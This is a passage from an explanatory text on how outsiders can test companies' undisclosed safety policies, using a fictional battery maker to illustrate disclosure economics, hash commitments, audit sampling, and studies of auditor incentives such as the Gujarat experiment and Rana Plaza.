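The 91% is probably too high for the whole list, though perhaps not by much, since other surveys of the time also found codes at most large American companies. *Corporate Codes of Ethics* (Schlegelmilch and Houston, 1990) cites research that put the share at three-quarters, compared with about 40% in Britain. Stevens lists two results from 1987, 76% in a survey of 300 senior executives from several countries by the Conference Board, a business research group, and 90% in a law firm's survey. The two surveys used different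 samples, which may explain some of the gap, but companies that had already hired lawyers to write a code may also have been more likely to answer a law firm's questionnaire.

A percentage can also mislead when its base is unclear. According to a summary of *Are corporations institutionalizing ethics* (1986), 279 of the Fortune 1000 replied, 80% of these were taking steps to build ethics into their operations, and the steps included a code in 93% of cases. If the 93% refers to all 279, about 259 companies had a code. If it refers only to those taking steps, the number is about 208, or 74% of the companies that replied. Someone who quotes "93% of the Fortune 1000" gets the base wrong and ignores the 721 companies that did not reply.

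Researchers have only weak ways to check for non-response bias. One is to compare early respondents with late ones, on the theory that someone who needs three reminders resembles someone who never answers. Kaptein and Schwartz report that response rates in the code studies they reviewed ran from 9.5% to 48%. One pair of researchers with a low rate used this comparison to argue that bias was not an issue, as their early and late respondents differed only in age and work experience. Kaptein and Schwartz still warn that a low response rate makes bias more likely. A company with no code may ignore every reminder, in which case even the latest respondents would not resemble it.

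Another way is to compare respondents and non-respondents using public information. Researchers who surveyed the Fortune 1000 in the mid-1990s did this with a sample of the non-respondents. Revenue, assets and profit did not differ significantly, but respondents had about 25,900 employees on average and non-respondents had 17,600. This difference matters because larger companies are more likely to have formal ethics programmes. Even companies of the same size may differ in their ethics programmes.

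The best remedy is to pursue a random sample of the silent companies until they answer. If Murphy had picked 50 of his 565 silent companies at random, telephoned until he reached someone at each, and found that 30 had a code, he could have estimated that 60% of the silent companies, or 339, had one. Adding the 214 gives 69% of the list. He would have learned more about the silent companies this way than by sending several hundred more questionnaires. Follow-up costs money, though, and for that reason Murphy sent only one round of questionnaires in his 2003 survey. The same difficulty arises with the AI Safety Index, which grades AI developers partly on their answers to a questionnaire.

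Murphy's surveys also contain some evidence on why companies keep quiet. In both 1992 and 1997, at least a dozen companies wrote back that they did not respond to any academic queries, so their refusal had nothing to do with whether they had a code. Among the companies that replied to the survey, the share that gave their ethics statements only to employees fell from 53% in 1992 to 37% in 2003. Murphy thinks this drop may be partly due to internet privacy policies, a new kind of ethics statement that is public by nature, so the companies had not necessarily become more open about their codes.

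### When silence should count against a firm

According to a well-known argument, none of these companies should have kept quiet unless it had something to hide. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose that the quality of firms' safety policies is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that any firm can show buyers its policy at no cost, and that buyers can verify it. Buyers pay more for a better policy, and if they cannot see the policy, they pay for the average quality they expect.

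If every firm stays silent, buyers assume each policy is average, at 0.5. A firm whose policy rates 0.9 loses by staying silent, so it publishes, as does every other firm above 0.5. The firms that are still silent now average 0.25, and buyers lower their estimate to match. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore publish too, which lowers the average of the rest to 0.125. This continues until only the worst firm has no reason to publish. This unravelling argument implies that buyers should assume the worst about a firm that stays silent.

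More than half of Murphy's respondents in 1992 kept their statements inside the firm, and it is very unlikely that all those statements were terrible. At least one of the assumptions must therefore fail in practice. Buyers may not notice or care that a firm is silent. Publishing may also have drawbacks for the firm, and buyers may not know whether it has a statement to publish.

#### If publishing is costly

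Suppose publishing a policy costs a firm *c*, measured on the same scale as quality. The cost might be a lawyer's time or what a rival gains by learning a test method. A firm of quality *x* now gets *x* − *c* if it publishes. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of the silent firms. Let *t* be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Firms below *t* stay silent, so their average quality is *t*/2, and the indifferent firm satisfies *t* − *c* = *t*/2. This gives *t* = 2*c*.

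At *c* = 0.1, firms with quality below 0.2 stay silent, and their average quality is 0.1. A firm of quality 0.15 would have only 0.05 left after publishing, so it prefers to stay silent and have buyers value it at 0.1. At *c* = 0.3, every firm below 0.6 stays silent and their average is 0.3, so a buyer who assumed the worst would be badly wrong about many of them. When *c* is 0.5 or more, no firm publishes, the average among silent firms is 0.5, and buyers learn nothing from silence.

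The average quality of the silent firms equals the cost of publishing, up to that limit. An outsider interpreting a refusal should therefore ask how much the firm would have lost by agreeing. Corran Cells would lose nothing by revealing the title and approval date of CS-14, so silence about them counts heavily against it. The full heat-test method may be valuable to a competitor, so silence about that should hardly change anyone's opinion.

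The model assumes that firms calculate carefully, which they often do not. The finance chiefs White and Montgomery contacted could have withheld a bad code, but Stevens quotes the pair's finding that some codes were "haphazard in design, superficial in content". Those companies seem to have sent whatever they had. This is a reason to treat the model's exact figures as illustrations, but the effect of cost on silence does not depend on them.

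#### If the firm may have nothing to show

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, some firms have no information to disclose, and the audience cannot tell them from firms that are hiding something. A workshop whose foreman tests every battery without a written rule could be mistaken for a firm with something to hide. So could a firm that may not share its policy because it contains a customer's confidential specification.

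Suppose quality is still spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure is free again, and a quarter of firms have nothing they can show. Those firms' average quality is 0.5, the same as for firms in general. Among the other three-quarters, firms below some quality level *t* also stay silent, because they can't be told apart from the firms with nothing to show. A firm at exactly *t* does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so the average quality of all silent firms must equal *t*. This gives *t* = 1/3.

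Suppose that 300 of 1,200 firms have no policy document, and that their average quality is 1/2. The other 900 have one, but the 300 with quality below 1/3 withhold it, and their average is 1/6. The 600 silent firms then have an average quality of 1/3, and half of them are silent only because they have no document to share. A buyer should think less of a silent firm than of a typical one, but assuming the worst would be unfair to most silent firms.

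Even a few innocent firms can stop the unravelling. If only 4% of firms have nothing to show, the average among silent firms is still about 0.17. But having nothing to show is a much weaker excuse for a firm that has already advertised a policy. Corran Cells cannot say that its foreman never wrote anything down, because it has told the public that a written policy exists. It could still say that a customer's confidentiality clause forbids showing the text, and the journalist should then ask for the parts the clause does not cover.

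#### If a published promise can end in court

Fear of liability discourages publishing, as a lawyer's fee does, but it may be greatest for the best firms. A policy that requires a test of every batch gives an injured customer more grounds for complaint than one that recommends tests "where practicable". Suppose buyers rate any silent firm's policy at 0.5. A firm with a policy rated 0.9 and expected legal exposure worth 0.5 would net only 0.4 by publishing, so it stays silent. A firm with a vaguer policy rated 0.6 and exposure of 0.05 would net 0.55, so it publishes.

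In that situation, some of the best firms stay silent along with some of the worst, and a buyer who prefers published policies may choose the vaguer policy. It is hard to say how often this happens. Firms have an incentive to exaggerate the risk of liability, and that risk is a weaker reason to refuse a private look under a confidentiality agreement, because the firm is then making no promise to the public. A firm that cites liability for not publishing needs another reason to refuse a private look.

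### Putting numbers on a claim and a refusal

An outsider can tell from these arguments which way an answer should move her opinion. To work out how far, she needs rates, and the ones here are invented.

Her starting estimate of 60% means that 600 of 1,000 firms like Corran Cells would have a written safety policy. If she asked all 1,000, 95% of the firms with a policy would say they have one, which is 570 firms. Of the 400 without a policy, 40% would also claim to have one, which is 160 firms, because the press officer assumes there must be one or because the firm is lying. The chance that a firm making the claim has a policy is therefore 570 out of 730, or 78%.

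Next she asks each of these 730 firms to show her the document in confidence. Suppose 30% of the firms with a policy refuse, for reasons like those above, and all the firms without one refuse because they have nothing to show. That makes 171 refusals from firms with a policy and 160 from firms without one. A firm that claims a policy but refuses to show it therefore has a 52% chance (171 out of 331) of having one. The refusal lowers her estimate by 26 points, more than the 18 points the claim had added.

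So after both steps she is slightly less confident than before she wrote the letter. The odds are still about even, so she shouldn't report that the firm has no policy, but she should take the refusal into account when she judges the claim.

The result depends heavily on the rates. In each row of this table one of them changes and the others stay as they were.

| Assumption | Chance of a policy after the claim | Chance after the refusal |
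|---|---|---|
| As above | 78% | 52% |
| 30% of firms have a policy | 50% | 23% |
| 90% of firms have a policy | 96% | 87% |
| 10% of firms without a policy claim one | 93% | 81% |
| 80% of firms without a policy claim one | 64% | 35% |
| 10% of firms with a policy refuse to show it | 78% | 26% |
| 60% of firms with a policy refuse to show it | 78% | 68% |

Two honest people can therefore reach 23% and 87% from the same refusal, only because they began with different views of the industry. More letters to Corran Cells won't settle that disagreement. The rate an outsider can most easily estimate better is the share of firms with a policy that refuse to show it. She can send the same request to several battery makers known to have policies, for instance because a large customer has read them. If most of those firms also refuse, she learns little from Corran Cells' refusal.

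Getting no reply to a letter should lower her confidence that a policy exists much less than an explicit refusal would. Suppose 70% of firms with a policy and 80% of firms without one ignore a letter from an ordinary cyclist. Of the 730 firms that claimed a policy, 399 that have one and 128 that don't would leave the letter unanswered. The chance that a silent firm has a policy is then 76%, down from 78% before she wrote. She should treat companies that say they answer no academic queries, as some told Murphy, the same way.

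The most informative request is one that nearly every firm with a policy would grant. Suppose that after the first refusal she asks only for the title page, with everything covered except the approval date, and that just 5% of firms with a policy would refuse this. Those firms are probably among the 171 with a policy that refused the first request, so the 5% should be taken from the original 570, which gives about 29 firms. Since another 160 firms have nothing to show, a second refusal leaves about a 15% chance that the firm has a policy. Taking 5% of the 171 instead would give about 9 firms and a chance of 5%, which is too low.

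She can then write that the company says it has a policy but would not show even its title page. This is accurate whatever the true rates are, and a reader who knows the battery industry better than she does can judge how much it proves.

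## Reading the policy in confidence

A firm that won't publish its policy may still agree to show it to one outsider, but everyone else then has to rely on that person's account of it. Transparency International UK, the British arm of an anti-corruption organisation, faced this problem when it graded arms manufacturers on their efforts to prevent bribery.

### Arms manufacturers that showed their documents

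Fish, Man and colleagues (2015), in *Defence Companies Anti-Corruption Index 2015*, graded 163 companies from 47 countries on 41 questions, such as whether the company gave its board members anti-corruption training. They placed each company in a band from A (at least 83.3% of the available points) to F (less than 16.7%). For the main index, they used only company websites and documents they could reach from them.

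The researchers also invited every company to submit internal material, and 63 did. Only 34 had done so for the first index, according to Transparency International UK (2012). The researchers read each company's documents, discussed them with the company and then graded the company a second time. They accepted only originals or excerpts from originals, so a manager's account of a policy earned no points. An excerpt is weaker evidence than a full text because the company picks it and may leave out an exception.

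This table counts the companies in each band, using the results that Fish and colleagues list company by company.

| Band | The 63 companies, public evidence only | The same 63, with internal documents | The other 100, public evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 3 |
| C | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 22 |
| E | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| F | 4 | 1 | 53 |

Fish and colleagues report that companies improved by an average of one band, rounded up from about 0.8. Twelve companies rose by two bands, 25 rose by one and 26 did not move. Most of the gain came from documents on how companies assess corruption risk and train their staff. Boeing scored 14% on risk management from public evidence and 93% with its internal documents, and rose from C to A overall.

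Internal documents could show that companies with the same score on public evidence were quite different. Sapura Secured Technologies, a Malaysian company, and Tatra Trucks, a Czech one, both scored zero on every part of the index from public evidence. With internal documents, Sapura rose to D and scored 60% on training, while Tatra stayed in F and scored no more than 8% on any part.

Howard Weissman, a lawyer who had worked at Lockheed Martin for more than 25 years, suggested in Global Compliance News that the poor grades were partly due to programmes being unpublished, but probably also to programmes being weak. The second set of grades supports both explanations. Of the 20 companies with a D or lower on public evidence that submitted documents, eight rose to C or better and 12 did not.

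Similar gains should not be expected from the 100 companies that submitted nothing. On public evidence alone, 68% of the companies that submitted documents were in bands A to C, compared with 13% of the others. Surveys of codes have the same non-response bias.

Confidential access also makes a missing document more informative. Only eight of the 163 companies showed publicly that they actively supported whistleblowing, and just 19 scored well even when internal material was counted. Of the 63 companies that submitted documents, 47 had offset deals, in which an arms seller agrees to invest in the buyer's country, but only 24 submitted any policy or procedure on the corruption risks of these deals. A company risks little by showing such a procedure in private, so one that sent other documents but not this one probably had no good procedure to show.

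### Whether private documents should earn credit

Raters measure a firm more accurately when they count its private documents, as Boeing's grades suggest. But if they count only public documents, anyone can check the score, and firms have a reason to publish.

The 2015 index shows why it matters that outsiders can check the grades. The four companies with an A on public evidence (Bechtel, Fluor, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon) were all corporate supporters of Transparency International's American chapter. Fish and colleagues disclosed this, and reviewers did not assess companies they had a connection to. A company that takes bribery seriously is also more likely to support an anti-corruption group, so the overlap isn't evidence of favouritism. A sceptic can check these four grades by reading the same web pages, but has to trust the researchers about the 13 companies that reached an A only with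 internal documents.

Transparency International stopped considering companies' internal documents in its *Defence Companies Index on Anti-Corruption and Corporate Transparency 2020* (2021) because it wanted the public to be able to scrutinise anti-corruption programmes and other companies to learn from them. Companies had four weeks to respond to a draft grade and could publish more in that time. Some asked for longer to make substantial changes to their public material, so the rule seems to have led to some new disclosure. Transparency International consulted legal experts, who identified no significant legal barrier to publishing what it asked for.

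The rule has a drawback, though. The researchers rarely asked for a full policy and instead looked for evidence that one existed, such as a company statement. They did not check whether the published information was complete or correct. A company could therefore earn points for an empty claim but none for a strict policy it never mentioned.

Firms that rate companies' social and environmental conduct for investors have the same disagreement. ISS STOXX's *Non-Public Information (NPI) Framework* (2021) let analysts use some internal documents, partly because companies held a lot of relevant information that they had not yet published. ISS STOXX's *Non-Public Information (NPI) Policy* (2026) reversed this by requiring analysts, from 11 May 2026, to refuse internal policies, standards and codes of conduct.

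S&P Global still gives some credit for private evidence in its Corporate Sustainability Assessment (CSA), an annual questionnaire for companies. According to S&P Global's *How to access and interpret your CSA results*, which covers the 2026 assessment, companies can earn points on some questions only with public evidence. On others, they can earn points with unpublished material but have to publish to get full marks. S&P may make a question public-only once publication becomes common in an industry or part of regulation. *Proposed Changes to the 2026 S&P Global Corporate Sustainability Assessment* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Anthesis, lists the question on responsible-AI policies among those S&P proposed to switch from private to public evidence.

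The two raters hardly differ on codes of conduct. S&P Global's *CSA Fundamentals and CSA Standard for Non-listed and Small Companies* (2025) lets unlisted companies use internal documents to answer questions about risk management, but gives points for a code of conduct only if it is public. If Corran Cells were unlisted and sent S&P both its risk procedure and its unpublished code, only the procedure would count. S&P also acknowledges that the quality of its assessment depends on how complete companies' submissions are.

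The best solution is probably to publish two scores, as Transparency International UK did in 2015. Readers could then see that Boeing had a strong programme on paper but had published only part of it. Neither a public-only score nor a single score combining public and confidential evidence would show this.

### Inspecting the document

Suppose Corran Cells agrees to let an investor read CS-14, its cell safety standard, at its office. The main danger is that someone wrote the document last week for her visit, so she should ask for things that would be hard to produce in a week.

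She should start with the full text. If the company offers only extracts, she should see the contents page first and choose the sections herself on the day, including the definitions and exceptions. This prevents the company from showing her only its best pages. The policy's length alone proves little, since a language model can draft twenty pages of plausible test instructions in minutes.

The version history lists each revision with its date, author and changes. A real standard accumulates small, routine corrections, such as a new job title or a lower temperature after a customer's complaint. A reviewer should also ask for the previous revision and compare the two. If the company's purchase terms cited revision 3 in 2024, the history should date revision 3 to that year or earlier. The creation date in the file's properties is poor evidence, because anyone can change it and moving the file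 to a new system can reset it by accident.

The approval minutes show who adopted the standard and when. Boards usually approve the minutes of one meeting at the next, so the reviewer should ask for the minutes of both meetings, with unrelated items redacted. To backdate the approval, the company would have to alter the records of two meetings, and several directors might notice.

The distribution list shows who received the standard and when. She can ask two of them, say the night-shift supervisor and a technician, to open their copies and find the rule on batch testing. If everyone's copy arrived the day before her visit, the company may well have written the standard for her. If the supervisor has had a copy for two years but has never opened it, the standard is probably genuine but unused.

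The exceptions log records each time a manager allowed staff to depart from the standard, and why. Orders run late and ovens break, so after three years the log would normally have some entries. An empty log suggests that the standard is new or that staff depart from it without asking, though the factory may just be very well run. Entries with batch numbers are especially useful because she can check them against the shipping records.

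Someone could forge any one of these papers in an afternoon, but to forge all of them, the company would have to make the dates, names and batch numbers match each other and the papers that suppliers and former employees still have. Even genuine papers are weak evidence of how often staff carry out the tests, so a reviewer would also need to sample the test records.

She and the company should settle what she may say in public before she opens the document. If they leave it until afterwards, a company that dislikes her findings can use the confidentiality agreement to keep her quiet. They could agree on a statement with blanks:

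> On [date] I read [all / these sections] of [title and revision], which is [number] pages long. The company withheld [passages] because [reason]. The document [requires / does not require] a heat test of every batch before release. I [saw / did not see] minutes recording that [body] approved it on [date]. I did not examine whether staff follow the policy. The company [paid / did not pay] me.

The company may ask the reviewer to leave out a test temperature, but it may not decide whether her statement says the policy "requires" or "does not require" something. It should also promise to quote the statement only in full, since "independently reviewed" on its website would suggest she checked far more than she did. She should remain free to warn a regulator about a danger to the public. Auditors of AI developers have to negotiate similar terms. The law may also stop an investor from trading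 if she learns something that would move the share price.

### Fixing the text with a hash commitment

Six months after the visit, Corran Cells could show a customer a weaker document with the same title. The investor kept no copy, so she couldn't prove that the document had changed. A hash commitment solves this problem without making the text public. The company publishes a short code computed from the document, which readers can later use to check whether a document they are shown is the same one.

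The code comes from a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. A widely used one, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but if someone changes a single comma, the result is completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string, or to work back from the string to the file other than by guessing. The company would use it like this:

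1. It generates a random string *r* of 64 characters.
2. It puts *r* in front of the policy text *d* and computes *h* = H(*r* ‖ *d*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
3. It publishes *h* with the date, the title and the revision number, and keeps *r* and *d* secret.
4. When it wants to reveal the policy, it publishes *r* and *d*. Anyone can compute H(*r* ‖ *d*) and compare the result with *h*.

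The random string *r* stops outsiders from testing guesses. Suppose a rival knows that a one-line policy reads "No cell may catch fire within N minutes at T degrees" and wants to find N and T. If N is a whole number from 1 to 120 and T is a whole number from 100 to 200, there are 12,120 possible sentences, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second. With *r* in front of the sentence, the rival would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values if it is 64 hexadecimal characters long. The company should fix the length of *r* in advance so that it can't later claim that the first lines of the policy were part of the random string.

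The date is only as reliable as the place of publication. A company can backdate its own web page, so it should also publish *h* somewhere it can't alter, such as a newspaper notice or a regulatory filing. It also has to keep the exact file, because resaving a word-processor document can change the hash even if the words stay the same.

If the hashes match, the company already had this text when it published *h*. The policy may still be bad, and the board may never have approved it or employees may never have read it. The commitment is more useful when combined with an inspection. The investor can take the file and *r*, compute the hash on her own computer and include it in her statement. A customer who later receives the file and *r* can then check that it is the document the investor read.

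A company can also cheat by committing to several versions. Corran Cells could publish four hashes on the same day, for standards under which no cell may catch fire within 10, 20, 30 or 40 minutes. Each version matches one of the hashes, so the company can later reveal whichever suits it. If a large customer wants 30 minutes, the company reveals the third version. If a cell catches fire after 12 minutes, it reveals the first and says that the cell met the standard.

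A numbered public register prevents this. An outside party, such as a regulator or a trade association, lists each hash with a number, date, title and revision, and never deletes an entry. Each title can have only one current entry, and a new one must identify the entry it replaces. If customers accept only registered hashes, the company gains nothing by publishing others elsewhere. It could still register its four versions as CS-14 to CS-17, so a customer should ask how many entries cover the same subject and have someone read all of them in confidence.

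The register can record a company's promise to reveal the text by a certain date, though it can't force the company to reveal anything. A company that breaks such a promise has fewer excuses than one that never made it.

### Revealing a single clause

Corran Cells may be willing to publish its rule on batch testing but not the heat-test method in the same document. If it has only hashed the document as a whole, it can't prove that the document contains the rule without revealing the rest. It should therefore hash each clause separately.

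Suppose CS-14 has 40 clauses. The company hashes each clause together with its own random string, producing *h*₁ to *h*₄₀. It joins these hashes in order, hashes the result and registers the final code. To reveal clause 7, it publishes the clause, its random string and the other 39 hashes. Anyone can then compute *h*₇, put it in seventh place and check that joining and hashing all 40 gives the registered code. Outsiders learn how many clauses there are, but not what the other 39 contain.

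Each clause needs its own random string because clauses are short and easy to guess. If they all shared one string, the company would reveal it when disclosing clause 7, and a rival could then work out clause 9 by trying the 12,120 combinations of minutes and degrees.

Publishing all the other hashes is clumsy for a manual with 1,000 clauses. The company can instead hash the clauses' hashes in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. To prove that a clause belongs to the manual, the company then has to publish about ten other hashes instead of 999.

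A genuine clause can still mislead if another clause weakens it. Clause 7 may require a heat test for every batch, while clause 31 lets the factory manager skip the test when an order is late. An outsider who sees only a hash for clause 31 cannot know this, but the investor who read CS-14 in confidence does. If she computed the registered code from all 40 clauses herself, she can state publicly whether any other clause weakens clause 7.

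## Testing whether the policy is followed

An investor who has read all of CS-14 knows what it requires and who approved it, but not whether the night shift follows it. Auditors test a control's design separately from its operation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing US-listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* covers controls, the rules and checks that a company uses to prevent errors in its financial reports. To test a control's design, an auditor checks whether it would work if competent people with the right authority carried it out as written. To test its operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether such people do carry it out that way.

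A rule requiring the quality manager to see the heat-test result before she signs a release form is well designed, but it isn't being followed if she signs a stack of blank forms every Monday. Staff can also faithfully follow a bad rule, such as one that lets her sign without seeing any result. It makes sense to check the design first, because a correctly completed form proves little if the rule behind it is useless.

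### One clause through the whole test

Suppose clause 12 of CS-14 reads "Every release needs safety sign-off". A sign-off could be just a nod, so the investor has to restate the rule as something that leaves a record. She and the company agree on a stricter wording that, for every batch that leaves the factory, the quality manager or her named deputy signed a form after the heat-test result came in and before the truck left. The investor can then check four things for each batch: the form, the signer's authority, the time of the test and the time of departure. They should settle the wording before she opens any files, because otherwise the company can excuse a missing signature by saying that the manager approved the batch by telephone.

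Some clauses require behavior that no one records. If CS-14 also says managers "put safety before deadlines", no form will show whether they do. She could look for batches that shipped late because a manager held them back. If she finds no usable evidence, she should list the clause as untested rather than followed.

Next she needs a list of every batch that clause 12 applied to. The dispatch ledger is a better source than the file of release forms, which omits any batch that left without a form. The company bills customers from the ledger, so it loses money if a batch is missing. Suppose the ledger shows 400 batches for the year. She should cover all twelve months, because staff who follow the rule in a quiet May might skip it when orders run late in October.

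#### How many records to check

Checking all 400 batches may take too long, so she draws a random sample. If a share *p* of the batches breach the clause, one randomly chosen batch is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* batches are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that she finds at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of batches in breach | 10 records | 25 records | 59 records | 299 records |
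|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, a reviewer needs to check about 3/*p* records, where *p* is the breach rate. That is 60 records at a rate of 5% and 300 at 1%. The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the full list. When it isn't, the chance is slightly higher. For example, if 20 of 400 records show breaches, checking 59 gives a 96% chance of finding one.

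If all 59 records are clean, she can say that a breach rate of 5% or more would very probably have put at least one breach in her sample. She can't say there is a 95% chance that the breach rate is below 5%, because that also depends on what she had reason to believe beforehand. Nor can she say there were no breaches. If a single batch left unsigned that year, the chance that it was in her sample is 59 in 400, or about 15%.

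The formula works only if every batch had the same chance of being picked. If Corran Cells picks the 59 records, it can leave out any that show a breach. Even if 341 of the 400 batches had no valid sign-off, the company could hand over the records for the other 59, and she would have no chance of finding a breach. Asking for more records would help only if she asked for more than the number of clean records the company had.

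She should therefore draw the sample herself. She generates 59 random numbers only after the company has given her the numbered ledger, and she asks for those files the same day. If the company knew the numbers in advance, it could remove awkward batches from the ledger, and if it had a week to produce the files, someone could fill in the missing forms. To find more breaches, she can also pick extra batches from days when the oven was broken or an order was late, but she should report those results separately because they don't represent the whole year.

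#### Following a batch through the factory

She then traces each of the 59 batches from the production line to the truck, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff. Auditors call this a walkthrough when they do it for one transaction. She compares the form with the oven's temperature log and the time the truck passed the gate. Suppose 57 batches pass all four checks and two fail. A shift supervisor with no authority to sign released one of the two, and the quality manager signed for the other on Tuesday morning, after the truck had left on Monday night.

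Two breaches in 59 batches is a rate of 3.4%, but at 95% confidence the total among all 400 batches could be anywhere from about 3 to 44. According to the PCAOB, a control doesn't need a perfect record to count as effective, so the cause of the breaches matters. If both happened while the quality manager was on leave, the factory probably has no proper cover for her, and the investor should check every batch that shipped on her days off.

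The PCAOB ranks the auditor's methods by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, reading the documents and carrying out the control again. To repeat the control here, she could give an independent engineer the test results for the 59 batches, without the signatures, and ask which batches he would release. If he rejects six that the quality manager passed, the sign-off may be a formality even though the paperwork is in order.

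Interviews can help explain what the records show, though the PCAOB warns that they are never enough on their own. She should talk to the quality manager, the deputy and the night-shift supervisors separately, without their boss in the room. "Do you follow clause 12?" invites a yes, so it is better to ask what happens if a truck is waiting at midnight and the quality manager doesn't answer her phone, or when someone last refused to sign. If nobody can remember a refusal in 400 batches, either the factory rarely produces a bad batch or people are signing without checking.

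Finally, she looks for batches that never entered the ledger. The haulier's invoices might show 409 collections, nine more than the ledger. Suppose the company sent those nine batches to a new customer as "samples", and the customer put the batteries straight into bicycles. She would not have found them even by checking every entry in the ledger. The company may argue that a sample isn't a "release", but cyclists are using these batteries too. Customers' delivery records and the serial numbers on returned batteries can reveal other missing batches.

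If the company blocks one of these steps, the outsider should say so in her findings. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor whose work is restricted must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. An outsider who was refused the haulage invoices can still report on the 59 batches, but not on "every release".

### Auditors who depend on the firm they check

Unlike the investor, who doesn't need Corran Cells to hire her again, most auditors depend on their clients for repeat work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on how much this matters, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court there had ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year.

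The plants hired and paid their own auditors. The rules included safeguards, such as a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and the threat of losing certification for a false report. But plants in the usual system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the required samples.

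The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings on unannounced visits |
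| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the rechecks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings.

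Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings in the usual system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives and not from more honest firms joining the new system.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own research centre, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. The pollution result is less solid than the one on false reports, because a few very dirty plants in the usual system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.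 The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, because they faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised that part. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks the readings. If nobody rechecks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still write a false report.

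Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but still had not introduced independent on-site rechecks in 2019. Its officials read the audit reports instead. The 80% figure therefore doesn't apply to the system Gujarat was running. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's new national rules also provide for random assignment.

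Corran Cells' customers could copy the full version by paying into a common fund, which would assign an inspector at random and pay an independent engineer to repeat one test in five. Bunched results like those in Gujarat are also a useful warning sign. If CS-14 forbids cells to catch fire within 30 minutes, and nearly every test sheet records 31 or 32, someone may be making up the numbers. But the cells might have been designed to barely pass, so the investor would have to retest some to find out.

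### The audits before Rana Plaza

An honest auditor can still miss the main danger if nobody asks them to check for it. Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Loblaws, a Canadian retailer that had clothes made there, had hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas to audit the site in 2011 and 2012, according to the case summary *Das v George Weston*. Both times Loblaws chose a "basic social audit", which covered some aspects of workplace safety but not the strength of the building or its compliance with building codes.

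The workers and families who sued pointed out that Loblaws' contracts required suppliers to obey local laws. The audit therefore failed to turn each contract clause into something to check. The clause on local laws should have led to checks of the building permit and an engineer's report. More careful sampling of wage slips could not have made up for leaving those checks out.

The narrow scope also protected the auditor in court. Apparel Insider's *Canadian court dismisses Rana Plaza class action* reports that the court found Bureau Veritas owed the victims no duty of care, because it had never undertaken to inspect the structure. *Court of Appeal Affirms Decision to Dismiss the Rana Plaza Class Action*, by Bennett Jones, the law firm that represented Bureau Veritas, calls the two inspections "limited social audits".

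The German company TÜV Rheinland audited another factory in the building, Phantom Apparel, in June 2012. According to OECD Watch, which tracks complaints against multinational companies, the complainants alleged that the auditors failed to report labour violations and called the building's construction quality good. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* replies that the audit did not cover the supporting structure. *More for show than safety*, by ECCHR, the human rights group that led the complaint, does not dispute that the structure may have been outside the audit's scope, but asks why the report mentioned construction quality at all. If the allegation is right, the auditors gave an opinion on something they had not tested, which is worse than leaving it out.

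The complaint went to a German government office that handles cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018) reports that the office recommended talks on whether audit reports should be more transparent and whether factory owners should pay for them.

### What staff report anonymously

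Staff may know about breaches that appear in no document. A packer at Corran Cells who loads the trucks at night can see which batches leave without a form, but she may not say so in an interview that her manager arranged. The investor could ask her in an anonymous survey whether she saw this happen in the past month. The answers can also show that a problem is common, whereas a whistleblower may know about only one part of the factory.

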